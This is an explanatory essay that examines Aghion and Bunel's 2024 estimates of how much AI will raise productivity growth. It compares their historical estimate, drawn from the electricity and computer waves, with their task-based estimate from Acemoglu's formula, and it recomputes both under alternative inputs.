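# Aghion and Bunel's estimates of how much AI will raise productivity growth

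## The paper, its origin in a French government report, and what its numbers measure

*AI and Growth*, a sixteen-page note by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published in June 2024, estimates how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to productivity growth over ten years. Aghion holds posts at the Collège de France, the business school INSEAD and the London School of Economics, and in 2025 he shared the Nobel prize in economics for his work on innovation and growth. Bunel was then at the École Normale Supérieure and the Banque de France, the French central bank.

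Aghion and Bunel estimate AI's effect on productivity growth in two ways. Their historical estimate assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity and computers once did, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Their task-based estimate uses a formula from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had used it to conclude that AI would add only about 0.07 points a year. With their own inputs, Aghion and Bunel get between 0.07 and 1.24 points from the same formula, with a central estimate of 0.68.

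Both estimates count only the gains from using AI to produce goods and services, like those that mechanisation brought to farms and the assembly line brought to factories. They leave out a large part of what AI might do, which is to help people find new ideas that lead to new products and new ways of organising work. Aghion and Bunel start from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of customer service agents at one American company, whose productivity rose by 14% in the first month with an AI assistant and settled about 25% higher after three months. They try to estimate the effect on the whole economy from narrow cases like this one.

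### Labour productivity, total factor productivity and potential growth

The historical estimate is for labour productivity, because the data it uses on electricity and computers are labour productivity data, while the task-based estimate is for total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers have more equipment. For example, a baker with a second oven bakes more loaves an hour even if technology hasn't changed. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital includes machines, buildings and software. The second oven counts as an extra input, so TFP rises only if the bakery gets more bread from the same hours and ovens.

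Both are additions to an annual growth rate, in percentage points (pp). Aghion and Bunel put France's potential productivity growth at 0.5% a year in the medium term, so a gain of 0.8 pp would raise it to 1.3%. Over ten years, Acemoglu's 0.07 pp a year amounts to a total gain of about 0.7%, and 0.68 pp a year to about 7%.

The estimates are of potential growth, the rate of increase in what an economy can produce with its workers and equipment in normal use. This excludes the effects of booms and recessions, so the estimates are hard to check against a few years of actual growth figures, which include them.

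### The Commission's report and its 250 to 420 billion euros

The historical estimate predates the note. In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, then the French prime minister, announced an Artificial Intelligence Commission to advise the government. Aghion co-chaired it with Anne Bouverot, board president of the École Normale Supérieure, and Bunel was one of the fifteen rapporteurs who assisted its members. The Commission gave its report, with 25 recommendations, to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from the French research data centre CASD.

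The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024) already contains the figures of 0.8 and 1.3 pp and much of the wording around them in the June note. The Commission also converted the figures into money, writing that French GDP would be €250 to €420 billion higher after ten years, an amount comparable to the value added of all French industry.

The sum is easy to redo. The Commission took 1.35% a year as France's medium-term growth rate without the gains from AI, and added 0.8 or 1.3 pp for ten years. It did not state a starting level of GDP, but about €2.7 trillion, close to the size of the French economy at the time, reproduces both ends of the range:

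- Without AI: 2.7 × 1.0135¹⁰ = €3.087 trillion
- With 0.8 pp more: 2.7 × 1.0215¹⁰ = €3.340 trillion, or about €253 billion extra
- With 1.3 pp more: 2.7 × 1.0265¹⁰ = €3.507 trillion, or about €420 billion extra

GDP would end up some 8% or 14% above the path without AI. Starting from a GDP of €2.8 trillion would give gains of €262 and €435 billion, so the arithmetic holds and does not depend heavily on the exact base. However, two pages after giving the range of €250 to €420 billion, the report refers back to a gain of €500 billion by 2034, which is outside that range.

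Its executive summary also contains the line that France's annual growth "could double". That is true only at the top of the range, where 1.35% becomes 2.65%. At the bottom, growth goes from 1.35% to 2.15%, an increase of about three fifths. (Productivity growth alone, at 0.5%, would more than double in either case, but the sentence is about economic growth.)

In a footnote, the Commission made a larger assumption, that employment would not change in response to the productivity gains. GDP is output per worker times the number of workers, so if AI raised productivity but reduced employment, part of the GDP gain would disappear. If employment in 2034 were 3% lower than it would have been without AI, GDP at the lower estimate would be €3.240 trillion, and the extra output would shrink from €253 billion to about €152 billion.

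The Commission based its optimism about jobs partly on a comparison of 321 French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. Employment grew faster in the adopting firms. But these firms may have grown by taking customers from the others, so the comparison cannot show how AI affects employment in the country as a whole. The Commission acknowledged this and relied instead on American studies that suggest a positive effect across entire industries.

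The euro figures also assume that France would get its full share of the gains from AI, which it did not do with digital technology. By the Commission's figures, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and 14% in France between 2001 and 2022, and the Commission blamed part of the gap on this failure. It said France would need investment, training and competition policy to gain from AI. The range of 250 to 420 billion euros is therefore better read as an estimate of the gains if France succeeds than as a forecast.

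### A temporary rise in growth, a lasting rise in output

The Commission and the note both describe a temporary rise in productivity growth, which economists call a transitory effect. Productivity grows faster while firms are adopting AI, then growth returns to its old rate once every firm that can use AI has adopted it.

The Commission graphed potential GDP with and without AI. In *The Growth and Employment Effects of AI*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco on 8 April, Aghion (2024) explained that the line with AI climbs more steeply for about ten years. After 2035, the two lines have the same slope, but the line with AI stays higher.

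The Commission's summary calls the increase in GDP "temporary", which could give the impression that the extra output vanishes. In the graph it does not. With the figures above, the economy would stay 8% or 14% larger than it would have been, year after year, and only the additional growth would stop. The task-based estimate has the same character, because Acemoglu's formula gives a total gain over ten years and no reason for growth to stay higher afterwards. (A lasting rise in the growth rate would have to come from new ideas, which both estimates exclude.)

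Aghion and Bunel reprinted the graph in June and changed only the vertical axis, which now shows potential productivity instead of potential GDP. The gap between the lines is the same for both measures only under the Commission's assumption about employment. Even then, the lines themselves would differ, because France's GDP and productivity grow at different rates without AI.

### How close the second estimate is to the first

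Before the note appeared, Aghion gave the result as a single round number. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 March 2024, he spoke of a rise in the growth rate of around 1% a year for ten years (minutes in OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). In San Francisco he applied the same figure to GDP per head and called it a "conservative average" of the electricity and computer waves, whose figures of 1.3 and 0.8 average 1.05.

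Acemoglu's much lower estimate came out that same April, and the June note was partly a reply to it. Aghion and Bunel kept the comparison with electricity and computers and added their own version of Acemoglu's calculation. They describe their central case, 0.68 percentage points, as of the "same order of magnitude" as the effect in the Commission's report.

Taken at face value, 0.68 lies below the whole historical range. But it is a TFP figure, and the two results become comparable only after a conversion. When better technology makes equipment more profitable, firms buy more of it, and labour productivity rises by more than TFP. If capital eventually grows in step with output, the relation is

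labour productivity growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

With a capital share of one third, the multiplier is 1.5. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a column by OECD economists, uses this multiplier to convert a set of estimates that includes Aghion and Bunel's.

| Estimate | As published (pp a year) | Measure | As labour productivity (pp a year) |
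|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.8 to 1.3 | Labour productivity | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Task-based, full range | 0.07 to 1.24 | TFP | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Task-based, central case | 0.68 | TFP | 1.0 |

After conversion, the central case falls near the middle of the historical range, so the two results agree more closely than Aghion and Bunel's phrase suggests. But the factor of 1.5 is a long-run value, because firms need years to build up their equipment. Within a single decade, the central figure could lie between 0.68 and 1.0.

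The agreement between the two estimates may not prove much. Aghion had co-chaired the Commission and Bunel had worked for it, so the same people produced both numbers, and they already knew the first when they chose the inputs for the second. The full task-based range is also so wide that it would have contained the historical estimate whatever central case they picked. They call 0.68 a "median" in the abstract and a "baseline scenario" later, but it is the result for one set of inputs, and they computed no distribution of which it could be the median.

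### The figures as others quote them

Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel's newspaper commentary *Ignore the doomsayers*, which also ran as *What AI means for growth and jobs*, makes the two measures easy to confuse. It describes both the historical and the task-based results as gains in "aggregate productivity growth" and doesn't mention TFP. A reader who mistook 0.8 to 1.3 for TFP, and multiplied by 1.5 to get labour productivity, would arrive at 1.2 to 1.95 and overstate the result by half. The commentary is also firmer about the 0.68 estimate, saying it "should be seen" as a lower bound. The note says only that it "may be seen as a lower bound", because the estimate ignores new ideas.

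Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put Aghion and Bunel's prediction at about 1 percentage point of labour productivity growth, a figure that does not appear in the note, and Acemoglu's at 0.1. Both are fair conversions, since they match the TFP figures of 0.68 and 0.07 multiplied by 1.5. Aghion's spoken "1%" is an average of the historical figures, and its match with the converted figure is a coincidence.

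A table in *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity*, published by the investment firm Apollo in February 2026, misreports Aghion and Bunel's estimates. It lists a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year over 10 to 20 years, and a cumulative gain of 2 to 6%. None of these numbers is in the note, which covers ten years. The table also names innovation and creative destruction, the replacement of old firms and products by new ones, as the key assumption, but Aghion and Bunel expressly left the production of ideas out of their estimates.

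The table contains another error. It gives Acemoglu's result correctly, but it lists an OECD paper at 0.2 to 0.5 pp over 15 to 20 years. The main estimates in *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) are 0.25 to 0.6 pp for TFP over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 pp for labour productivity.

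## The estimate from electricity and computers

The historical estimate rests on four premises:

1. AI is a technology of the same kind as electricity and computing.
2. The rise in labour productivity growth during each wave measures what the technology added.
3. AI's wave falls in the decade from 2024.
4. The gain carries over to today's economies, including France's.

Economists call a technology general purpose if it spreads to most industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. In *Economic Impacts of AI*, the slides for his San Francisco talk, Aghion (2024) described the method as extrapolating from earlier technologies of this kind, and added that the benchmark "may be too pessimistic or too optimistic". AI plausibly fits the definition, but that does not determine how much it will raise productivity growth, and two past cases are a small sample. The note does not include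 steam, the usual third case. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2016), in *The role of production factor quality and technology diffusion*, cite figures in which world GDP per head grew by 0.3% a year during the first industrial revolution, up from less than 0.1% before it. These figures do not measure labour productivity in a leading economy, so they cannot simply be used to lower the bottom of the range. They do suggest that a technology can transform industry and still add only a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth.

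### Two subtractions, and the choice of baseline

The data come from the same three French economists, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat. *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (2014) describes how they assembled data on output, hours worked and investment for 13 countries from national accounts and the work of economic historians. Aghion and Bunel took average growth in output per hour during each wave and subtracted the average for the years before it. The last column below subtracts the average for the years after the wave instead.

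| Wave | Before | During | After | Gain over the years before | Gain over the years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 pp | 1.7 pp |
| Computers, United States | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 pp | 1.2 pp |

With the later baseline, the historical estimate would be 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points a year instead of 0.8 to 1.3. Aghion and Bunel chose the more cautious comparison. A good reason to prefer it is that the years after both waves were slumps. Productivity growth in France, the Netherlands and Spain was weak or negative through the 1930s, and the period used for the American figure, 2008 to 2017, begins with the financial crisis.

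In both cases, however, the "after" figure is 0.4 pp below the old growth rate, whereas a transitory effect alone would have returned growth to that rate. Aghion and Bunel mention the market power of large technology firms as one possible reason in the American case. Forces other than the spread of a new technology can evidently move growth by 0.4 pp a year, which is half of Aghion and Bunel's estimate from computers.

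The estimate depends even more on the dates chosen for the wave itself. The electricity window ends in 1932, which includes the first years of the Great Depression. Bergeaud and colleagues date the end of Europe's upswing to 1928 and put growth in the euro area countries between the First World War and that year at around 5% a year, compared with about 1.6% before the war. A window ending in 1928 would give a gain of more than 3 percentage points, which is too large to attribute to electricity alone.

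### Why electricity took decades to pay, and when AI might

Aghion and Bunel rely on the economic historian Paul David for the timing. In a nineteenth-century factory, a water wheel or steam engine turned a long central shaft that powered every machine. Similar machines had to stand side by side along the shaft, even if another arrangement would have suited the work better. Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor left this layout unchanged, and the factory gained little. From the 1910s, engineers could give each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed the shaft and could arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

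Bergeaud and colleagues summarise David's further reasons for the delay. Firms had no reason to scrap steam and water equipment that still worked. The full gain required a new factory, including the building. Few architects and electrical engineers knew how to design one, and they learned only by doing it.

The length of the delay depends on the starting date chosen. In March 2024, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission put it at "some twenty years" after the invention, and dated the proliferation of AI innovations to about ten years earlier. A twenty-year delay starting in 2014 would last until 2034, the end of the forecast decade, so the Commission's forecast depended on AI spreading faster than electricity did. The Commission argued that generative AI is much easier to deploy and suits service jobs, and gave the example of video game studios that outline a game in two months instead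 of six. In June, Aghion and Bunel put the delay at about thirty years. They counted from the 1990s, when machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data, gained ground on hand-written rules, so their delay would end in the 2020s.

The conclusion that the gains were close stayed the same even though both the lag and the starting date changed in three months. Other choices would give different dates. Inventors had a practical dynamo by 1867, but American industry didn't begin converting to electricity in earnest until 1914 to 1917. Counting the same lag of about fifty years from the 1990s would put the gains in the 2040s.

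The argument that AI will raise productivity after a shorter lag than electricity did is stronger than the argument for any particular date. Electrification was delayed until old steam engines wore out, whereas AI runs on computers and networks that firms already have. Aghion pointed out that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while Netflix took two and a half years. But opening an account is closer to buying an electric motor than to redesigning the factory, and the redesign took much longer. *Le numérique, principal facteur du décrochage de la productivité française* (Villani, Auger and colleagues, 2026), a French Treasury study from September 2026, still found that AI's effects were not clearly visible in aggregate statistics.

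A late start would lower the ten-year estimate. If the full gain that Aghion and Bunel expect began in 2029 instead of 2024, it would raise average growth over the decade by only 0.4 to 0.65 percentage points a year.

### How much of each rise came from the technology

Aghion and Bunel left out 1914 to 1920 to keep the war and reconstruction from distorting the comparison. This removes the wartime fall in productivity but probably keeps much of the recovery. If the war had lowered output per hour by 10% and Europe had made up the loss between 1921 and 1932, recovery alone would have added about 0.9 pp a year, leaving 0.4 of the 1.3 pp for everything else. The 10% is an illustration, but Bergeaud and colleagues attribute the European rebound largely to reconstruction and catching up. They place Europe's main gains from electricity and other inventions of the same era after the Second World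 War.

Britain is a useful comparison because little of the fighting took place on its soil. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that electricity added more to productivity growth in Britain between 1913 and 1950 than in the euro area or the United States. Yet Britain's trend barely changed after the First World War, while France and Germany, which the war had hurt most, rebounded at about 6% a year. The comparison is imperfect because weak competition also held Britain back, but it suggests that recovery from the war explains the rebound better than electricity does.

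Growth accounting is a more systematic way to separate these causes. It starts from the identity

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked

and then assigns pieces of each term to particular technologies. For electricity, Bergeaud and colleagues compared TFP with electricity production per head across countries from 1905 to 2010, after allowing for education and the age of equipment. In their preferred estimate, a doubling of electricity per head raises TFP by between 5 and 6%. That amounts to 0.42 pp a year in the euro area between 1913 and 1950, or about 0.6 pp of labour productivity if capital grows in step with output. This is about half of the 1.3 pp.

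The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no contribution to TFP to about 0.8 pp. It is also an average over 37 years, and electricity may have added more than the average in the 1920s. David found a similar proportion using a different method. TFP growth in American manufacturing rose by 5 pp between the 1910s and the 1920s, and he attributed about half of the rise to the spread of electric motors that drove individual machines.

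Besides reconstruction, the internal combustion engine, modern chemistry, the telephone and radio could also explain part of the remainder, since they spread in the same decades. Aghion and Bunel's "electricity wave" combines the effects of these technologies with that of electricity, so to repeat it, AI would have to raise productivity growth by more than electricity alone did.

The studies disagree more about computers. Villani and colleagues cite work by Kevin Stiroh in which the industries that make digital technology or use it heavily account for the whole American acceleration of the 1990s. This probably overstates the contribution of computers, since an industry that uses many computers can also improve for other reasons. American retailers, for example, were free to build large out-of-town stores. Bergeaud and colleagues, by contrast, could explain only about 35% of the wave in American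 TFP with computing, education and newer equipment together. In their figures, American labour productivity growth was 0.56 pp higher in 1990–2010 than in 1974–1990, and 0.29 pp of that increase came from more capital per hour, which includes the computers themselves.

The 0.8 pp estimate may be too low because the baseline years, 1984 to 1995, already include gains from computers. Subtracting growth in those years leaves only the increase in those gains. Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* compared steam in Britain with electricity and computing in the United States, in a format that matches earlier work on computers by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. It found that computing's contribution was already relatively large before 1995.

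Crafts also found that computing contributed more than electricity, the reverse of what Bergeaud and colleagues found. Crafts counted productivity gains in the industries that make the technology and the extra equipment in the industries that use it, while Bergeaud and colleagues mostly estimated the benefits that spill over to the rest of the economy.

As a rough adjustment, if computers account for between a third and all of the computer gain, and electricity for half of the electricity gain, the historical estimate falls from 0.8–1.3 pp to about 0.3–0.8 pp a year. This calculation mixes TFP with labour productivity and ignores Crafts's point about the baseline, so it indicates the size of the problem but is not a replacement estimate.

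### Whether the gain carries over to France

Aghion and Bunel measured the electricity wave in Europe and the computer wave in the United States. Bergeaud and colleagues' growth accounting covers longer periods, so it can be used to look for each wave in both places.

| Change in labour productivity growth | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity: 1890–1913 to 1913–1950 | 1.76% to 2.85% (+1.1 pp) | 1.82% to 1.49% (−0.3 pp) |
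| Computers: 1974–1990 to 1990–2010 | 1.27% to 1.83% (+0.6 pp) | 2.77% to 1.28% (−1.5 pp) |

The American figures support Aghion and Bunel's estimate. The United States benefited from wartime demand but had no war damage to repair, and its gain in the electricity period was still 1.1 percentage points, close to their 1.3.

The European figures show that a before-and-after comparison can prove little. Europe's annual productivity growth fell by 1.5 pp as computers spread, but computers did not cause the fall. Europe had been catching up with the United States since 1945, and the end of that process lowered growth by more than computers could add. Policies that brought more low-skilled people into work also lowered average productivity growth. AI could likewise raise French productivity without any visible acceleration in growth, or arrive during an acceleration that has other causes.

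France gained less from computers than the United States did. Villani and colleagues calculate that output per hour grew 0.6 pp a year more slowly in France than in the United States between 1997 and 2019. Industries that produce digital technology account for 0.4 pp of the gap and industries that use it heavily for another 0.4 pp, while the rest of the economy did slightly better in France. The Commission had found much the same for 1997 to 2006 but still applied the American gain of 0.8 pp to France.

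This split matters for AI because a country that buys its AI from abroad may miss the gains from producing it, so wider adoption could close only part of such a gap. Over those years, productivity in the industries that produce digital technology rose fivefold in the United States but only doubled in France.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. According to official statistics for 2025, about 18% of firms use AI in both France and the United States. But a European Investment Bank survey found that 24% of French firms use generative AI, compared with 36% of American ones. France may do better with AI than it did with computers, but not necessarily as well as the United States.

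### What history includes and task counts leave out

Defenders of the historical comparison have a good reply to the growth accounting, which is that the task-based estimate only adds up savings on work that people already do. The main gain from electricity came from a new kind of factory, and no count of the tasks in an old factory would have predicted it. A historical growth rate also includes gains from the assembly line, from new products and in industries far from the original invention.

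Bergeaud and colleagues accept much of this. They note that growth accounting captures reorganisation and spillovers poorly, and that their estimate for electricity is probably too low for periods when firms learned to use power more efficiently. They cannot explain between 0.6 and 1 pp of yearly growth with their two technologies and other measured causes, and they name assembly lines as one likely source. If the assembly line needed the electric motor, part of that unexplained growth belongs to electricity. David added that ordinary statistics miss many improvements in quality, which would make the true gain larger still.

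The unexplained growth also includes better management and new ways of financing firms, so the reply does not show that all of the 1.3 pp was due to electricity. The reply also makes the timing harder to defend, because reorganisation was the slowest part of electrification and factories saw little benefit until it was under way. The more AI's eventual gain depends on reorganising firms, the less of it is likely to arrive in the ten years from 2024.

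## The task-based estimate and why it is ten times Acemoglu's

The task-based estimate uses a formula from Acemoglu (2024), *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Aghion and Bunel changed three of its four inputs, and those changes account for the tenfold gap between the two estimates. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, also describes the two papers as using the same formula with different assumptions.

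### Hulten's theorem and the formula

The formula applies a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. When some tasks become cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by those tasks' share of GDP times the percentage cost saving. If tasks worth 5% of GDP become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same labour and capital.

The theorem assumes competitive markets, and it is exact only for small changes, because larger savings shift spending from one task to another. The resulting error is too small to explain the disagreement with Acemoglu. In Aghion and Bunel's central case, the cost of producing today's output falls by 6.8%. Even if every product needed its tasks in fixed proportions, the economy could use that saving to produce 7.3% more, which is close to the 6.8% gain the theorem gives.

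Acemoglu split each of the two terms in half:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour share

The first two inputs give the share of GDP in which firms will use AI. The exposed share covers tasks that AI could do or speed up, and the profitable share is the fraction of those in which using AI pays within ten years. The last two inputs give the cost saving. AI reduces the labour a task needs but not the cost of buildings or equipment, so the formula multiplies the labour saving by labour's share of total cost.

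| Case | Exposed share | Profitable share | Labour cost saving | Labour share | Gain over ten years | pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | 0.199 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.70% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, lowest | 0.185 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.65% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6.84% | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 12.40% | 1.24 |

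Acemoglu's ten-year figure is easy to mistake for an annual one. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the April draft of his paper, warned that he predicted a gain of 0.71% over a decade, not 0.71 percentage points a year, and added that the annual figure would have been plausible. Two months later, Aghion and Bunel estimated a gain close to 0.71 percentage points a year.

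Their central case is 9.7 times Acemoglu's result. The gap is the product of three ratios:

- Exposed share: 0.60 ÷ 0.199 = 3.0
- Profitable share: 0.50 ÷ 0.23 = 2.2
- Labour cost saving: 0.40 ÷ 0.27 = 1.5

In the central case, firms use AI profitably in tasks worth 30% of GDP. In Acemoglu's, they do so in 4.6%.

Aghion and Bunel's central estimate of 0.68 pp a year is well above what the middle of their input ranges implies, because they took the labour cost saving from the top of its range and the exposed share from near the top. The midpoints of the three ranges (0.43, 0.515 and 0.335) give 0.43 pp a year. If each input were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the average result would also be 0.43 pp, with about a 13% chance of exceeding 0.68 pp.

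### Exposure: shares of tasks and shares of jobs

Acemoglu's 19.9% relies on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-4 to assess some 19,000 tasks in O*NET, the American government's database of occupations. They rated the share of each task that AI could do as none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. Acemoglu dropped every task rated at half or less, grouped the rest by occupation and weighted the occupations by their total wages. Aghion and Bunel credit the 19.9% to Eloundou and colleagues, but Acemoglu calculated it.

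Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. It uses an index that scores occupations by how closely the abilities they require, such as oral comprehension, match ten applications of AI, such as translation. An occupation is "highly exposed" if it scores above the median occupation. Half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed by definition, and the 60% means only that these occupations employ somewhat more than half of American workers. The figure would stay at 60% even if AI improved enough to double every score.

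Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that their index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms, but Aghion and Bunel used it that way. They noted that the 60% was not a share of GDP and assumed that the exposed share of GDP would be similar. But they described the 60% as a share of tasks, when it is a share of jobs. Lawyers, for example, count as highly exposed, so the central case treats all of their work as exposed, including speaking in court.

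The exposed share is the weakest input and contributes most to the gap with Acemoglu's estimate. Lowering it to 19.9%, with everything else unchanged, reduces the central case from 0.68 to 0.23 percentage points a year.

There is a better argument for a high exposed share. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites the same research by Eloundou and colleagues as finding that language models could at least partly automate about 50% of tasks. Acemoglu's cut-off excludes many of these tasks, although a firm can still save money when AI does half of a task. An exposed share of 50% would give 0.57 pp a year. However, a wider definition of exposure should go with a smaller average saving, because AI is unlikely to save 40% of the labour in a task if it can do only a quarter of it. The central case instead combines a wide definition with the largest saving.

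The ratings also date from 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. Acemoglu left out their broadest measure, which includes what software built on language models might eventually do, because he thought it unlikely to matter soon. That now looks too cautious. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) compares two rounds of an international survey of adults' skills and finds that exposure has risen in high-income countries, mainly because the tasks within occupations have changed. Greater exposure would raise the estimate, but the study measures exposure relative to other workers, so its results can't be used as a new share in the formula.

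### When using AI pays

Both figures for the profitable share come from research on computer vision, software that recognises things in images. For 414 tasks in American businesses, Svanberg and colleagues compared the cost of workers with the cost of a system that would do the task equally well. In one example, a bakery's five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients, and automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. In their model, engineering alone costs $1.8 million at the start and $240,000 a year for maintenance. Few firms have enough of any one task to recover these costs, and the tasks that would be profitable to automate account for only 23% of the wages that firms pay for vision tasks.

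Aghion and Bunel object that using 23% for a ten-year forecast assumes that costs will not fall for a decade. They are right, because the 23% reflects costs at the time of the study. Acemoglu nonetheless presents it as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years.

The problem with Aghion and Bunel's own 50% is that it treats a fall in the price of computing as a fall in the cost of a whole system. Svanberg and colleagues simulated the cost of a whole system falling by 10%, 20% or 50% a year. Aghion and Bunel took an estimate that the price of computing falls by 22% a year, and read from the graph that about half of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate after ten years. But computing is a tiny part of the cost of these systems. At the study's prices, running one costs about $800 a year for each full-time worker it replaces, compared with nearly $2.9 million for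 engineering over five years. Svanberg and colleagues had also already included the 22% decline in their base case, which gives 23%. To reach 50% this way, data and engineering would have to become cheaper at a similar pace.

The top of the range, 80%, requires system costs to halve every year. Aghion and Bunel justify this scenario with the growth of computing power in language models, which doubled every nine to ten months. That trend largely reflects developers spending more on computing, so it is weak evidence that prices are falling. They acknowledge that doubling capacity does not necessarily halve costs. Acemoglu considers even a 10% annual fall in costs aggressive, because programming and data do not get cheaper as fast as chips. Such a fall would raise the profitable share to about 30% and his ten-year total to about 0.9%.

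The case for 50% is stronger if it starts from the fact that most firms pay for a language model that already works instead of building their own. Svanberg and colleagues tested a similar case, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, and the profitable share rose to 49%. It would reach 88% if a single system could serve the whole American economy. They also expect language models to transfer between settings more easily than vision models do, though many firms would still have to adapt them to specialised knowledge. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that language and vision models are similar enough for the vision results to be a guide.

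*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the vision research. The earlier model assumed that a system either replaced the worker in a task or went unused. In the new one, firms can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people, which is often cheaper because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. When each firm builds its own system, the work worth automating accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. That share rises sharply when firms can share one system, and Li and colleagues expect it to be considerably larger once language models are included.

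If the 11% directly replaces the 23%, it lowers Aghion and Bunel's central case to 0.15 pp a year. It may instead measure the pay that firms save, in which case it replaces the product of the profitable share and the labour cost saving. That product is 6% for Acemoglu (0.23 × 0.27) and 20% for Aghion and Bunel (0.50 × 0.40), so 11% lies between them. With an exposed share of 60%, the estimate would then be 0.38 pp a year.

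Both papers' calculations have a flaw involving the same distinction. Svanberg and colleagues modelled systems that take over a task completely, which would save nearly all of its labour cost. But both papers multiply their share of profitable tasks by the labour cost saved when workers kept doing the task with AI's help. That kind of help needs only a subscription, so it should be profitable in many more tasks than full replacement is. Both estimates may be too low on this point.

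### Three experiments on labour savings

The evidence on savings comes from three studies:

- Sida Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster.
- Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases. With ChatGPT they were 40% faster, and graders scored their work 18% higher.
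- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the customer service agents whose results open Aghion and Bunel's note. Productivity rose by 14% on average, but the best fifth of agents did not improve.

Acemoglu averaged the last two to get 27%. He left out Peng's study because the task was narrow and well defined, and Copilot had been trained extensively on similar code. Including the study would raise the average to 36% and his published ten-year total from 0.66% to 0.89%.

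Aghion and Bunel get 40% by including Peng's study and replacing the 14% for customer service with 25%. They treat 14% as the gain in the first month and 25% as the lasting one. Acemoglu treats 14% as the average effect, and so do Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, whose paper, as published in 2025, puts it at 15%. Agents did improve as they used the tool, which is a reason to use the higher figure in a ten-year forecast. Giving Peng's programming experiment a third of the weight in an estimate for the whole economy is harder to justify. Without it, the average is 32.5% and the central case is 0.56 pp a year. Keeping Peng's study but using the published 15% instead of 25% gives 0.63 pp.

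The average also mixes increases in output per hour with reductions in time per task. An agent who resolves 25% more cases per hour needs 20% less time for each, so the labour saving is 20%. Correcting this lowers the central case only slightly, to 0.66.

All three studies tested AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Today's models are far better, which suggests larger savings on the same tasks. But the researchers chose tasks that suited AI, and the formula applies their results to every task that counts as exposed.

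### The labour share and tasks that are harder for AI

Aghion and Bunel took the labour share of 0.57 from Acemoglu's April draft because they had no better source. In the version published in *Economic Policy*, Acemoglu lowered it to 0.535 because exposed tasks are more common in industries where labour accounts for less of the cost. This reduced his ten-year total to 0.66%. The same change would lower Aghion and Bunel's central case to 0.64 percentage points a year.

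Acemoglu also argues that AI will save less in tasks that are hard for it to learn because they have no clear measure of success. Drafting, transcribing and keeping records are easy in this sense, while diagnosing, advising and hiring are hard. Can Yeşildere labelled a sample of 500 tasks by hand for the paper, and Acemoglu used the labels to train a statistical model that sorted the rest. By wages, 72.6% of exposed tasks turned out to be easy. For the others he assumed a labour saving of 7%, half of the gain in customer service. With the labour share included, the overall savings are 14.4% for easy tasks and 3.7% for hard ones:

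0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 = 0.53% over ten years

Acemoglu considers this more reasonable than 0.66%, though he concedes that no one could know the true saving on hard tasks when AI had barely affected them. The 7% is a guess, and AI has improved since then, which is a reason to think the guess is too low.

Aghion and Bunel do not distinguish between easy and hard tasks. If the same 27.4% of their exposed tasks saved only 7%, their central estimate would fall to 0.53 pp a year. The drop would probably be larger, because their exposed share is three times Acemoglu's and the additional tasks are likely to be harder. If all of the additional tasks were hard, the estimate would be about 0.26 pp a year.

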